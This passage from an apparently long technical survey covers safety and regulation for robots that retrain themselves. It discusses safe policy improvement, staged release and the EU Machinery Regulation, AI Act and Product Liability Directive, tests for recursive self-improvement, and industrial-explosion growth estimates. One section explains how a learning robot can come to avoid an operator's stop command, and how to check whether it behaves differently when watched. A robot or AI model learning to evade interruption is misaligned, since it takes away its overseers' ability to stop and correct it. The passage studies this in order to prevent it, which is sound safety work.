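The *Seldonian framework*, from 2019, lets designers set limits on behaviour, and can return no solution if the evidence is too weak. Suppose a robot may crush the cup in at most 1% of grasps, and this must hold with 95% confidence. After 200 grasps without a crushed cup, the rate could still be as high as 1.5%, so the method should return no solution. After 300 without a crushed cup, the upper bound is just under 1% and the policy can pass. The framework does not protect against harms the designers left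 out, such as scalding somebody with the contents.

Both methods also assume that the recorded data represent the conditions the robot will meet. A new floor or a worn gripper can make that assumption false even if the software hasn't changed.

Zhou and colleagues describe a different approach by Fulton and Platzer (2019), whose system revises a model of the physical world, the control rules and the proof of safety together. While it runs, the system discards models that do not match what it observes. A delivery robot might start with one model of braking on dry floors and another for wet floors, and drive slowly enough to be safe under both. If its braking then matches only the dry-floor model, it can discard the wet-floor model and speed up.

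The guarantee holds only while an accurate model remains among the candidates. If the floor is oily and neither model accounts for that, the proof no longer applies to the real robot. The method also covers only structured changes to models and controllers. According to Zhou and colleagues, nobody has yet extended such guarantees to arbitrary changes in the improvement procedure, such as a new rule for selecting training data.

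### Staged release and rollback

Because no single test can establish whether a changed robot may run, Luo and colleagues recommend releasing changes in stages. A new version first runs in an isolated software test, then in guarded physical trials within declared limits. For an arm, these limits might at first be soft objects, low speed and nobody within reach. Each stage should produce a record of which assumptions it tested and which it did not, because success with a soft toy at low speed is not evidence that the arm can handle a glass at full speed.

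If the new version does badly, the developers can return to the old one. Luo and colleagues recommend restoring a bundle of compatible versions rather than a single part, because an older policy may not work with the current memory format or control software.

Rolling back to the old policy cannot repair a bent gripper, and that policy may behave differently on the damaged hardware than it did before the trial. Limits on the number and severity of trials must therefore be in place before the new version moves.

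### Retesting only what changed

Repeating every test after every update would be too slow and would put people and hardware at risk. Zhou and colleagues propose reusing evidence whose assumptions still hold and running new trials to replace the rest. This requires a record of which component versions each test covered, so that the affected results can be marked out of date when a component changes.

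| Change | Evidence that may no longer hold | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New policy weights | Accident rate, reliability of alarms | Safety on old and current tasks, including during adaptation |
| New encoder | Alarm threshold | Missed failures and false alarms with the new features |
| New units or control timing | Filter limits, stopping distance | Commanded against actual movement, and delays |
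| Revised reset | Safe starting position | Where the robot and the objects end up |
| New gripper | Force limits, recovery routines | Contact force and recovery on the new hardware |

Good design can reduce the amount of retesting. If a separate controller enforces a speed limit that the policy cannot change, developers may be able to reuse the measured stopping distance after the policy retrains. They would have to measure it again after a change to the brakes, the load or that controller. If only the policy keeps the robot slow, the measurement may no longer be valid after any retraining.

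Selective retesting can still miss a connection that nobody recorded. Someone who changes the lighting to help the grasping camera may not realise that it now causes glare in the camera that detects people. Some general tests therefore need repeating even when, according to the record, nothing relevant has changed. Zhou and colleagues present selective retesting as a research direction, and neither survey reports a test of it over several generations of a robot that revises its own improvement procedure.

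### Learning from being stopped

A robot's response to a stop command can also change as it learns. Suppose a delivery robot can go past a workbench, where it succeeds 90% of the time if left alone, or take a detour that succeeds 70% of the time. An operator stops half of its trips past the workbench. If the robot counts those stopped trips as failures, the workbench route appears to succeed only 45% of the time, so the robot learns to take the detour and avoid the operator, even though no one intended this.

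Orseau and Armstrong (2016) call a learner *safely interruptible* if interruptions teach it neither to avoid nor to seek being stopped. Whether this holds depends on the learning rule. Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning method, moves its prediction for an action towards

*r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *a*′ is the action that comes next. If the operator stops the robot, *a*′ is the stop, and its low value makes the route look worse. Q-learning instead uses

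*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*),

the value of the best action available in the next situation. At the workbench, the best action is to carry on, so the interruption does not lower the value of the route. The robot still has to make enough uninterrupted trips to learn what carrying on is worth. Orseau and Armstrong also show how to modify Sarsa so that it has this property.

The result assumes that a stop is an action imposed on the robot. If the log instead records a stopped trip as a failed delivery, Q-learning will also learn to avoid the workbench. Methods such as RECAP have the same problem if people label stopped attempts as failures, because the value function learns from how attempts ended and will give low values to the situations before a stop.

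Crediting the robot when a person had to rescue the task causes the opposite error. Luo and colleagues' method, TORL-VLA, avoids this by not crediting the robot's actions before a takeover with success that comes after it.

Choosing between versions can bring the bias back even if the learning rule is neutral. If a system keeps the version with the most deliveries per hour, it will favour one that rarely passes the operator. Counting interrupted trips separately and comparing versions only on matched routes would reduce this bias.

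A safely interruptible robot also doesn't learn from being interrupted. If the operator stops it because it nearly hits people at the workbench, it should learn to take another route. Training therefore has to penalize the near misses themselves, whether or not the operator stops the robot.

None of this ensures that the robot will stop in time. A new version may move faster or carry a heavier load, so developers have to measure its response to the stop command again. They can also compare its routes with the operator present and absent to check whether it has learned to avoid the operator.

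## Laws and standards for machines that keep learning after sale

The law, as well as the developer, determines whether a changed robot may run. Product-safety law has traditionally required a machine to be checked before sale, on the assumption that it would go on behaving in much the same way. A robot that retrains every week does not fit that assumption. One solution is to approve a range of changes in advance. The manufacturer describes how the product may change, an assessor reviews the description, and the changes it covers need no new approval. European and American law both include versions of this approach, but neither yet has a complete one for robots.

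### What is in force in December 2026

New robots sold in the EU in December 2026 are still covered by the Machinery Directive of 2006. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces that directive. Dealers may keep selling robots that manufacturers lawfully placed on the market before the changeover.

| Date | What starts to apply in the EU |
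|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | New liability rules, for products placed on the market after that date |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's rules for sensitive uses of AI, such as biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, and matching rules for machinery |

### Safety functions that learn

A *safety function* carries out a protective measure, such as stopping an arm when a person comes close. The Machinery Regulation puts safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning in its strictest group. The group includes both safety components sold separately and systems built into a machine. For a built-in system, the strict procedure applies to that system but not to the rest of the machine.

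The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, confirms that this group must have an outside assessment. The assessor is a *notified body*, an independent organisation designated by a member state. It can examine a representative design, approve the manufacturer's quality system, or check an individual machine. Approving the quality system seems to suit frequent updates best, because it covers how the manufacturer makes and tests changes. Manufacturers assess most other machines themselves.

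The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A person detector that keeps training in the warehouse clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the term covers a detector that learned from data but stopped learning before sale. If the term does not cover it, the manufacturer may be able to avoid a notified body, but only by following official standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

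Whether the strict procedure applies also depends on what the learning system is for, rather than how much harm it could do. A policy that swings heavy boxes around performs no safety function, so if a conventional laser scanner stops the robot near people, the manufacturer can usually assess the robot without outside help. That is reasonable as long as the scanner works whatever the policy does, but less so if the robot's safety depends on behaviour the policy has learned, such as slowing down near people, which nobody designed as a protective measure.

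Some requirements apply to learning machines whoever assesses them:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment has to include hazards that it can foresee, at the time of sale, from the machine's intended evolution.
- The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, where the change "could lead to hazardous situations".

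Read literally, the last rule would forbid almost any retraining of a large policy, because changing billions of weights could always produce a dangerous movement in some situation. A more workable reading is that the robot may learn only within limits that learning cannot change, such as a speed limit in a separate controller. The regulation leaves some room for this reading, because where the state of the art cannot meet a requirement, the manufacturer has to come as close to it as possible.

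The machine must also collect evidence of any change to its installed software. Manufacturers must make it possible to keep a log of safety-software versions for five years after each upload, and data on the decisions of software-based safety systems for one year. The log and the decision data are only for showing the authorities that the machine complies.

### When a change makes a new product

Under the Machinery Regulation, whoever makes a *substantial modification* to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new assessment. People who modify their own machines for private use are exempt. A change is substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

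- It happens after sale, by physical or digital means.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It calls for new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

This definition leaves out many changes that matter for safety. An unplanned update that makes an arm move dangerously fast is not a substantial modification if lowering the arm's speed limit would solve the problem. A planned update never counts as one, even if it increases the risk, although the machine must still meet the safety requirements. The rule also refers to the person or company that "carries out" a modification, but it is hard to identify who that is when a robot has retrained itself.

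The AI Act defines a substantial modification more broadly. According to *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, it is a change that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan and that affects whether the system complies. A change can meet this definition even if it does not require a new guard.

The Act also describes how to approve changes in advance. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a learning system are not substantial modifications if the provider fixed them in advance at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the assessment must have covered these changes, whereas a new software architecture or a new purpose can require a new assessment. A robot maker could therefore specify weekly retraining on new packages, but a robot that taught itself to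 lift people would have a new purpose, even if the documentation mentioned "continuous improvement".

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that the systems' biased outputs influence their later inputs. The household robot that skipped wine glasses had this kind of feedback loop. The article does not specify how much feedback is acceptable.

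### How the Omnibus changed the rules for machinery

In July 2026 the European Union amended both laws through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for products by a year, to 2 August 2028. It also moved machinery to a part of the Act where most of those rules, including Articles 15 and 43, do not apply directly.

Similar requirements are supposed to return through the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add them through *delegated acts*, detailed rules that it adopts under powers given by the main law. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including those in Article 15 on feedback loops, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

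Article 43 is not on that list. Unless the Commission adds something similar, machinery will still have its own test, based on whether the manufacturer foresaw or planned the change. A notified body would probably examine the manufacturer's plan for changes to a learned safety function, but the manufacturer could both write and approve the plan for a learned picking policy.

*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks, describes the aim as reorganising the duties rather than removing them. How well this works will depend on what the delegated acts contain. In August, there were still no official AI standards under the Machinery Regulation. Until there are, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act, once those are available.

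The new requirements will cover only high-risk AI. For a machine, this generally means AI that is a safety component, or is itself the machine, where the law also requires an outside assessment. The Omnibus clarifies that AI used only for automation or better performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A picking policy could count as a safety component for that reason, but it would still not be high-risk if the law lets the manufacturer assess the robot without an outside body.

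### Advance approval for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system, the *predetermined change control plan*. Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on AI-enabled devices two years later. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission.

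The plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes. The second explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, and what results each version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

The plan for a program that looks for tumours in scans might allow retraining on images from a new scanner, provided the program still finds at least 95% of tumours in a separate test set and raises no more false alarms than before. A plan to "learn from experience" would be too vague, because nobody could check in advance what it permits.

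| | Who describes the permitted changes | Who reviews them before sale | What happens to a change outside them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA plan | The manufacturer | The FDA | It may need a new submission |
| AI Act | The provider | The provider or a notified body | It needs a new assessment if it affects compliance or purpose |
| Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer | A notified body for learned safety functions, usually the manufacturer for the rest | It needs a new assessment only if it also creates risks that call for certain new protections |

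A robot maker could adapt the FDA's format. But developers of a medical program can often test a new version on thousands of stored scans in an afternoon, while robot developers have to run each new policy on a real arm. Measuring its accident rate that way could take 100 hours or more.

### Liability for what a robot learned

If a robot that passed its assessment later hurts someone, the manufacturer may still have to pay compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it counts software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

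Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, the lack of a safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. Anyone else who substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control becomes liable as its manufacturer.

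A manufacturer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. An injured person has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. This could help someone who would otherwise have to explain why a robot's new weights moved its arm differently from the previous ones.

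### The United States and China

No US federal agency approves warehouse robots before sale, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no standard specifically for robots. Employers must follow general rules, such as those on guarding machinery and cutting off its power during maintenance, and keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. These duties continue after every update, but they give manufacturers no way to get a range of updates approved in advance. State law mostly governs liability for injuries.

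China's national safety standards for industrial robots are based on earlier editions of the international standard ISO 10218. The 2018 version of China's Product Quality Law lets a producer avoid liability by proving that the defect did not exist when the product entered circulation. A manufacturer might use this defence for behaviour that a robot learned later. An injured person could reply that the ability to learn something dangerous was a defect from the start. The Civil Code separately requires producers to act on defects they discover after sale, for example by warning users or recalling the product.

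### Contact limits and balancing robots

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation, including its tools, load and surroundings. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, but it strongly influences industrial practice. The American standard R15.06 adopts it.

The 2025 edition incorporates guidance from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 document on robots that work beside people. That document's contact limits depend on the part of the body. The force limit for the chest is 140 newtons for steady contact and 280 for a brief impact. The limit for the face is 65 newtons for steady contact, with no higher allowance for an impact. The document also limits pressure, because a sharp corner can injure someone with little force.

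The guidance turns the force limit into a maximum speed:

*v* = *F* / √(μ*k*), with μ = 1/(1/*m*ₕ + 1/*m*ᵣ),

where *F* is the permitted force, *k* the stiffness of the body part, and *m*ₕ and *m*ᵣ the effective masses of the body part and the robot. For a chest, *k* is 25,000 newtons per metre and *m*ₕ is 40 kilograms. A robot with an effective mass of 10 kilograms may then move at up to 0.63 metres per second. If it learns to carry heavier boxes and its effective mass rises to 20 kilograms, the limit falls to 0.48. The robot could therefore become unsafe without moving any faster.

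The standard allows a robot's movements to change over time, but it has no procedure for approving a policy that keeps changing. The risk assessment covers a particular application, so the measurements may no longer apply if the robot starts using a different tool, load or part of the workspace.

ISO has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that actively keep themselves stable and may fall if their power is cut. The Machinery Regulation already requires that an emergency stop create no additional risks, and it allows the stop to trigger protective movements, such as a step that lowers the robot to the ground. If the robot has learned how to make that step, retraining could change how well its emergency stop works.

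### A warehouse robot that retrains every week

Suppose a manufacturer sells a wheeled robot with one arm to an EU warehouse in March 2027. Each weekend, the manufacturer retrains the robot's picking policy on recordings from its whole fleet. A fixed laser scanner stops the robot near people, and a separate controller limits its speed.

The manufacturer can probably assess this robot itself. Its risk assessment must consider what weekly retraining might change, such as how far the arm reaches or how heavy a box it tries to lift. Because the manufacturer planned the updates, they do not count as substantial modifications, but every version must stay within the robot's defined task and movement space. If version 31 starts reaching across a walkway outside that space, the robot no longer complies, even if it picks boxes faster.

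If the weekly training also updates a camera system that detects people and stops the robot, a notified body has to assess that system. The log of safety-software versions would grow to about 260 entries in five years. From August 2028, new rules should also require the manufacturer to deal with feedback loops. For example, a detector that stops the robot early might rarely record people at close range, and so get worse at recognising them at that distance.

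The warehouse might then train the robot on its own recordings to stack boxes on higher shelves, which the manufacturer never planned. If the robot could now tip over and needs a counterweight, the retraining is a substantial modification, so the warehouse takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to assess the modified robot.

If version 31 injures a worker, the manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that the robot was safe in March, because it supplied the update. The directive does not cover the warehouse's crushed stock, because it excludes property used only for professional purposes. The worker generally has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is responsible, but the safety system's decision data may be deleted after one year. It may be impossible to establish what the robot had learned by the time of the accident unless the manufacturer keeps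 each version's weights and test results for longer than the machinery rules require.

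## Whether physical self-improvement compounds, and how fast

A robot's self-improvement compounds only if what it gains in earlier rounds of training makes later rounds more effective. A warehouse robot that retrains every weekend may keep getting better at picking boxes even if its fiftieth weekend of training is no more effective than its first. Zhou et al. and Luo et al. each propose a test for compounding, and the two tests can give conflicting results for the same robot.

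### Six levels, from L0 to L5

Zhou and colleagues grade a robot by whether it makes lasting changes by itself, whether those changes reach its improvement procedure, and whether the gain carries over to other tasks.

| Level | What the system changes by itself | Where the gain appears |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing lasting, or only with people intervening or labelling | Not graded |
| L1 | The policy or the harness | The task it practised |
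| L2 | The improvement procedure as well | The task it practised |
| L3 | The policy or the harness | Other tasks |
| L4 | The improvement procedure as well | Other tasks |
| L5 | The same as L4, with independent evidence of recursive gain | Other tasks |

One way to define a task is by the sequence of skills it needs. By this definition, lifting a cup from a table and lifting one from the top of a cabinet are the same task, because both need only a grasp. Taking a cup out of a closed cabinet is a different task, because the robot also has to open the door. Using the same skills in a different order also counts as a different task.

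To state the condition for L5, let Φₖ be the improvement procedure after *k* revisions, *S* a robot with its stored experience, and *J* the protected evaluator's score for the robot that the procedure produces. Each revision must satisfy

*J*(Φₖ(*S*)) > *J*(Φₖ₋₁(*S*)).

The new procedure must produce a better robot than the old one does from the same starting point, with the same experience and budget. If the old procedure takes a robot from 50% success to 60%, and the new one takes an identical robot from 50% to 70%, the revision passes.

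A robot can pass this test without its progress speeding up. If it already succeeds 70% of the time, it has fewer easy mistakes left to correct, so its next round might add only 5 percentage points even under the better procedure. A curve of one robot's success over time therefore can't show whether its improvement is recursive.

The condition is also hard to meet because it applies to every revision. If each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, the chance of detecting all of five real gains in a row is only 33%.

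### Tracing a gain to earlier lessons

A search program that tries random edits and keeps the best might produce several better procedures in a row without getting better at finding them. Luo and colleagues therefore test whether the improver's *repair knowledge* (what it has kept about why earlier repairs worked) makes its next revisions better.

Let *I*₀ be the improver before it learned from earlier repairs, and *I*₁ the same improver afterwards. Both receive the same new failures, *F*, and each designs a learning procedure. *J* now stands for the success of a robot trained by that procedure from a common starting point. The first condition, R1, is

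*J*(*I*₁(*F*)) > *J*(*I*₀(*F*)).

For the second condition, R2, the improver *I*₁ revises itself after studying a further set of repairs. Let *I*₂ be the result when it can use its repair knowledge, and *C* the result when it revises itself from the same records without that knowledge. R2 requires

*J*(*I*₂(*F*)) > max{*J*(*I*₁(*F*)), *J*(*C*(*F*))}.

The revised improver must do better than the improver it came from, and better than the control that lacked the earlier lessons.

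Suppose an improver that writes reward code has learned to recognise slipping grasps from a pattern in the camera images. On new failures, arms trained with its rewards succeed 68% of the time, compared with 60% for arms trained with rewards written without that lesson, so R1 holds. The improver then rewrites its own instructions. If arms trained with its new rewards reach 75% and arms trained with the control's rewards reach 71%, R2 holds too. If the control's arms also reached 75%, the rewrite would still be useful, but the earlier lessons would not explain the gain.

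The two tests can give opposite results. Luo and colleagues allow people to help, so a robot that learns from human labels could satisfy R1 and R2 and still be at L0. A random search that happened to find a series of better procedures could reach L5, but it would fail R1 because it had learned nothing from its earlier edits.

### Where three systems stand

RECAP retrains a policy using human labels and corrections, ENPIRE's coding agents revise training code, and ASPIRE's agent saves notes on how to repair robot programs. The levels in the table follow from Zhou and colleagues' rules.

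| System | L0–L5 | Evidence in Luo and colleagues' terms |
|---|---|---|
| RECAP | L0, because its lasting changes depend on human labels and corrections | Better behaviour under a fixed procedure |
| ENPIRE | L2 for pin insertion, because it changes the training code but practises and tests one task | Agents revise the procedure and keep lessons, without a controlled test of R1 |
| ASPIRE | L3, because its notes belong to the harness and help with other tasks | Earlier repairs help a fixed coding model write later programs, which is close to R1 |

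RECAP's low level reflects its dependence on people, not how well its robots work. A higher level also doesn't necessarily mean a system is closer to recursion. ASPIRE is above ENPIRE because its gains carry over from one task to another, although its method of diagnosing failures and writing notes stays fixed.

ENPIRE comes closest to R1. New agents used a summary of its pin-insertion search to install a graphics card, but the paper has no matched run without the summary. Under Zhou and colleagues' definition, moving from pins to graphics cards may not count as crossing tasks, since both experiments concentrate on insertion.

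### Why recursion remains undemonstrated

Several robot systems already have improvers that learn. Luo and colleagues found no physical study that removed what the improver had learned, kept everything else the same, and measured how much worse the improver became. The closest results all have other possible explanations.

HARBOR, a system that designs and tunes rewards, took 30 minutes instead of 4 hours to redesign the reward for stacking three simulated cubes when it could use its accumulated experience. But it had worked on the same task before, so the result does not show that its lessons help with new failures. AURA writes training plans for robots using a database of earlier plans and results. Without the database, the share of its plans that would run at all in simulation fell from 99% to 38%. But the database also contains human feedback, and the comparison does not separate the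 effect of that feedback from the effect of what AURA learned by itself.

PhysEvo's improver also revises its own diagnostic tools. The system scored 62.0% on unseen layouts in simulation, compared with 47.2% for the strongest published alternative. Showing that the revised tools contributed to that gain would require running the same system with the tools frozen.

Stored lessons can also make performance worse. In MC-EvoBench, a test in the video game Minecraft, an agent's success at a stage that required stone tools fell from 15% to 5% when it could use experience from related tasks.

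Developers of software agents have already run comparisons similar to the ones needed here. In HyperAgents, agents designed rewards for a simulated four-legged robot. After the same number of rounds, the median score was 0.372 when the improver could revise itself and 0.213 when it stayed fixed, with five runs of each. This is good evidence that revising the improver helped, but it does not show which lessons mattered. The robot was also simulated, so a failed reward wasted only computing time.

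An agent that performs its task better is not necessarily better at producing improved agents. In AIDE², a research agent that had been through seven accepted revisions took charge of the next round. It scored 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the version designed by people, a result the paper calls inconclusive. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, another system of self-modifying coding agents, an agent's own test score correlated only weakly (0.27 to 0.44) with the quality of its descendants. Developers who always keep the robot with the highest success rate could therefore discard the one whose successors would have improved most.

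Zhou and colleagues reach the same conclusion under their own definition. They also point out that no benchmark yet tests whether revising a robot's improvement procedure makes its later improvement more effective.

### The proposed experiment in two rounds

Luo and colleagues describe an experiment that could settle the matter for one kind of improver, such as a program that writes rewards or edits a skill library. It has four steps:

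1. The improver with its lessons and the improver without them receive the same new failures, tools and budget, and each designs a learning procedure.
2. Each procedure trains a robot from the same starting point, and a protected check scores the results. This tests R1.
3. The improver with its lessons then studies new repair records and revises itself twice from the same starting version, once with its earlier lessons and once without.
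4. Both revised improvers design procedures, which train two more matched robots. This tests R2.

The new failures must be of kinds the improver has never learned from, because otherwise it could reuse an old repair without having learned anything general. The language model, tools and budget must also stay the same, so that the lessons are the only difference.

If the lessons are in a memory file, the researchers can easily withhold them by restoring an earlier copy. This is harder if the improver learned by changing its own weights. Restoring the old weights would also undo other parts of the improver, so the control in the second round would no longer start from the same version. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that such an improver needs a different test for R2.

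To save robot time, the researchers would screen candidate procedures in simulation or on stored recordings. If one candidate per improver passes, they would need to train four policies on hardware, because the policy taught by *I*₁ is used in both rounds. Luo and colleagues estimate that one repetition would take about 1,200 practice attempts, based on the budget of an earlier system called FIERCE. The estimate excludes testing, resets and repeating the experiment with other kinds of failure.

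One repetition would prove little, because training the same policy twice can give different results. Suppose success rates vary between identical training runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and each policy gets 50 test trials. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% with 80% power then takes about 23 repetitions. Each repetition needs 1,400 attempts, and each attempt takes two minutes including the reset, so testing one family of failures would take about 1,070 robot-hours.

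The experiment would take one robot 45 days of uninterrupted work, or eight robots, each in use half the time, about 11 days. A well-equipped laboratory could manage that, so robot time alone does not explain why nobody has published such an experiment. Researchers would also need an improver that has already learned something worth testing.

### What one lesson costs

An improver learns from records of earlier revisions, and each record costs at least one full round of learning and testing on a robot. The time this takes is

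*T* = *N* × *t* / (*n* × *u*),

where *N* is the number of attempts, *t* the time for each one including the reset, *n* the number of robots, and *u* the share of the time that they are in use.

If a lesson requires 300 practice attempts and 50 tests, and each attempt or test lasts two minutes, it takes 11.7 robot-hours. A robot in use half the time would supply about one lesson a day. QT-Opt's seven arms made nearly 5,000 grasps a day, but used this way they would give an improver only about seven lessons. Each lesson would also be uncertain, since a 60% success rate measured over 50 trials has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

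More robots can supply separate lessons at the same time or divide up the attempts in a single round, but both help less when each new idea depends on the result of the last one. *最先跑通具身智能RSI的，未必是模型最强的公司*, a Chinese trade column by 智讯智库 (2026), cites a related point by the AI researcher Noam Brown that many AI agents can think about a mathematical problem at once, but machine learning research has to wait for training runs and experiments, which often have to happen in sequence.

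In Xiao and colleagues' experiments with ENPIRE, eight agents with eight robots solved Push-T about 2.5 times as fast as one agent with one robot. This result is hard to extrapolate. If each doubling of the fleet keeps multiplying speed by the same factor, a tenfold speedup would take nearly 190 robots. But the result is also consistent with 31% of the single robot's time going on steps that can't be divided among robots. In that case, no fleet could be more than 3.2 times as fast as one robot.

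A robot can pass the tests for recursion without improving explosively, because its rate of improvement depends on how much each revision adds. If every revision makes learning 20% faster than before, ten revisions make it 6.2 times as fast. If the first revision adds 20% and each later one adds half the previous percentage, learning never becomes more than about 1.5 times as fast as it was at the start.

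### Robots that build robots

More robots would ease some of these limits, and robots might eventually build them. This growth can compound even if learning does not. If a factory's robots build a second factory like the first, capacity doubles without any new ideas.

The idea that physical self-improvement compounds is central to work on an "industrial explosion" at Forethought, a research organisation. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill judge the case for recursive self-improvement to be stronger in physical industry than in software. They expect AI to direct human workers first, then autonomous machines to build copies of themselves, and finally factories to build products with atomic precision. They also discuss the case for physical output doubling every week and how natural resources would limit this growth.

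AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* gives a slower estimate. Using US government data on what each industry buys from the others, it concludes that a fully automated economy would double its physical output about once a year, compared with once every few decades now. The argument assumes that AI able to do people's mental work could also do physical work, because the necessary machines would be fairly easy to build and their labour would be cheap.

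A simplified calculation shows what such estimates depend on. Let *y* be the value of the goods that a set of machines makes in a year, after paying for materials and energy, as a share of the machines' own value. If a share *s* of those goods becomes new machines and a share *d* of the machines wears out each year, the stock of machines grows at the rate

*g* = *sy* − *d*,

and doubles in about 0.69/*g* years. Machines that make 85% of their own value in a year and lose 15% to wear will double in about a year if all their output becomes new machines. If half the output goes to other uses, such as homes and cars, doubling takes 2.5 years.

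*g* would have to be about 36 for the stock to double every week. The machines would then have to make more than 36 times their own value every year, about 43 times the amount needed to double the stock in a year.

Growth could also speed up as factories gain experience. Under *Wright's law*, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Suppose each doubling reduces the work needed to build a robot by 20%. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes 0.8 years and the one after that 0.64. An endless series of these doublings would take five years in total, so the formula predicts infinitely many robots by then. Some limit must stop this growth, and a forecast depends mainly on which limit comes first.

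Smarter AI would not necessarily change this pattern. If it learned ten times as much from every robot built, that would be equivalent to a little over three extra doublings of experience. Costs would drop once by about half, then keep falling by 20% per doubling as before. AI would permanently speed up growth only if it raised that 20% rate.

### How fast robot production grows now

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production grows by an average of 26% a year, doubling about every three years. The pace varies widely between types of robot. Output cannot rise much above current trends until new factories open.

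High-precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, accurate movement, would hold back robot production, though most other parts would not. Current supply would limit production to roughly 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times current output, or about 750,000 four-legged robots. Epoch AI expects both limits to rise as suppliers respond to demand.

A thirtyfold increase takes about five doublings. At the average pace for all robots, humanoid production would reach the present limit in about 15 years. If production doubled every year, it would get there in five.

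These totals do not show how many robots are used to make other robots. A delivery robot or a camera drone counts toward them but adds nothing to next year's production capacity. A better measure of how close the industry is to self-replication would be the hours of human work that go into each new robot, including mining the metals, making the chips and building the factory.

### What could slow the doublings

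As automation spreads, the work humans still do increasingly limits robot production. If robots take over 90% of the work in making a robot, each hour of human work can produce at most ten times as many robots as before. Growth then depends on the remaining 10%, such as repairing unusual faults or installing new equipment. If robots take over 99%, the limit rises to a hundred times as many. The last few tasks therefore matter most, and they are likely to be the hardest for robots to learn.

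Reliability affects both how well a robot is built and how long it remains useful. Suppose a robot assembles other robots in 500 steps each and gets each step right 99% of the time. Without inspection or repair, fewer than 1 in 100 finished robots would be free of mistakes. If it got each step right 99.9% of the time, about 61% would be.

Wear can then cancel much of the growth. In the earlier formula, a population of machines that would double in a year without wear has *g* = 0.69. If half of the machines fail each year, *g* falls to 0.19 and doubling takes 3.6 years.

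Rapid growth also leaves less time for testing. A gearbox fault that appears after 2,000 hours of use takes 12 weeks to show up in a robot that runs day and night. Testing many robots at once can reveal random faults, but it doesn't make each gearbox wear faster. If the number of robots doubled every week, it would grow about 4,000-fold in those 12 weeks, and nearly all the robots could have the fault. Tests under heavier loads can speed up wear, but engineers then have to show that this wear resembles the wear from normal use.

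Materials ultimately limit growth in the number of robots. If 17,000 humanoids doubled in number every week for a year, there would be more than nine billion robots for each person alive, so weekly doubling could last only a short time on Earth, even if the machines for it existed. Yearly doubling would reach such limits much later, but mines, power stations and parts suppliers would all have to grow at nearly the same pace, and the slowest of them would hold back the rest.

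### Whether better researchers or simulators could relax the limit

Robots such as ASPIRE's can benefit from a better language model even if their own improvement isn't recursive, and companies are automating the research behind such models. 智讯智库 reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, AI did most of the work from start to finish in 26% of the company's research by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A robot whose improver came from such a company might improve much faster. But that gain would not count towards R1, because it would not come from lessons learned by repairing robots.

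Better AI researchers could also get more from each experiment. If a robot arm misses a grasp, it may lack a recovery movement or have a wrong contact model. A good researcher would choose a trial that distinguishes between these causes and also helps the robot learn. In Dream-RSI, a software system that 智讯智库 describes, an agent tested search strategies on records of its earlier searches. On one kind of programming task, it then reached similar performance while cutting the number of attempts by a factor of 1.8 to 2.4. A similar reduction on a robot would roughly halve the number of physical rounds.

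Choosing experiments better can reduce how many are needed, but it does not shorten the ones that remain. If a round takes seven days of practice and three days of physical tests, eliminating the practice would make the round only about 3.3 times as fast.

Simulation could save more, because an improver might try thousands of training procedures without moving a robot. Some learned world models already rank policies fairly well. Researchers tested one, WALL-SS, in 600 matched trials covering six tasks, five versions of a policy and 20 starting positions. According to 智讯智库, the model preserved 89% of the real ranking. But ranking training procedures is harder than ranking finished policies, because the simulator has to be accurate throughout training, including about mistakes that only a half-trained robot makes.

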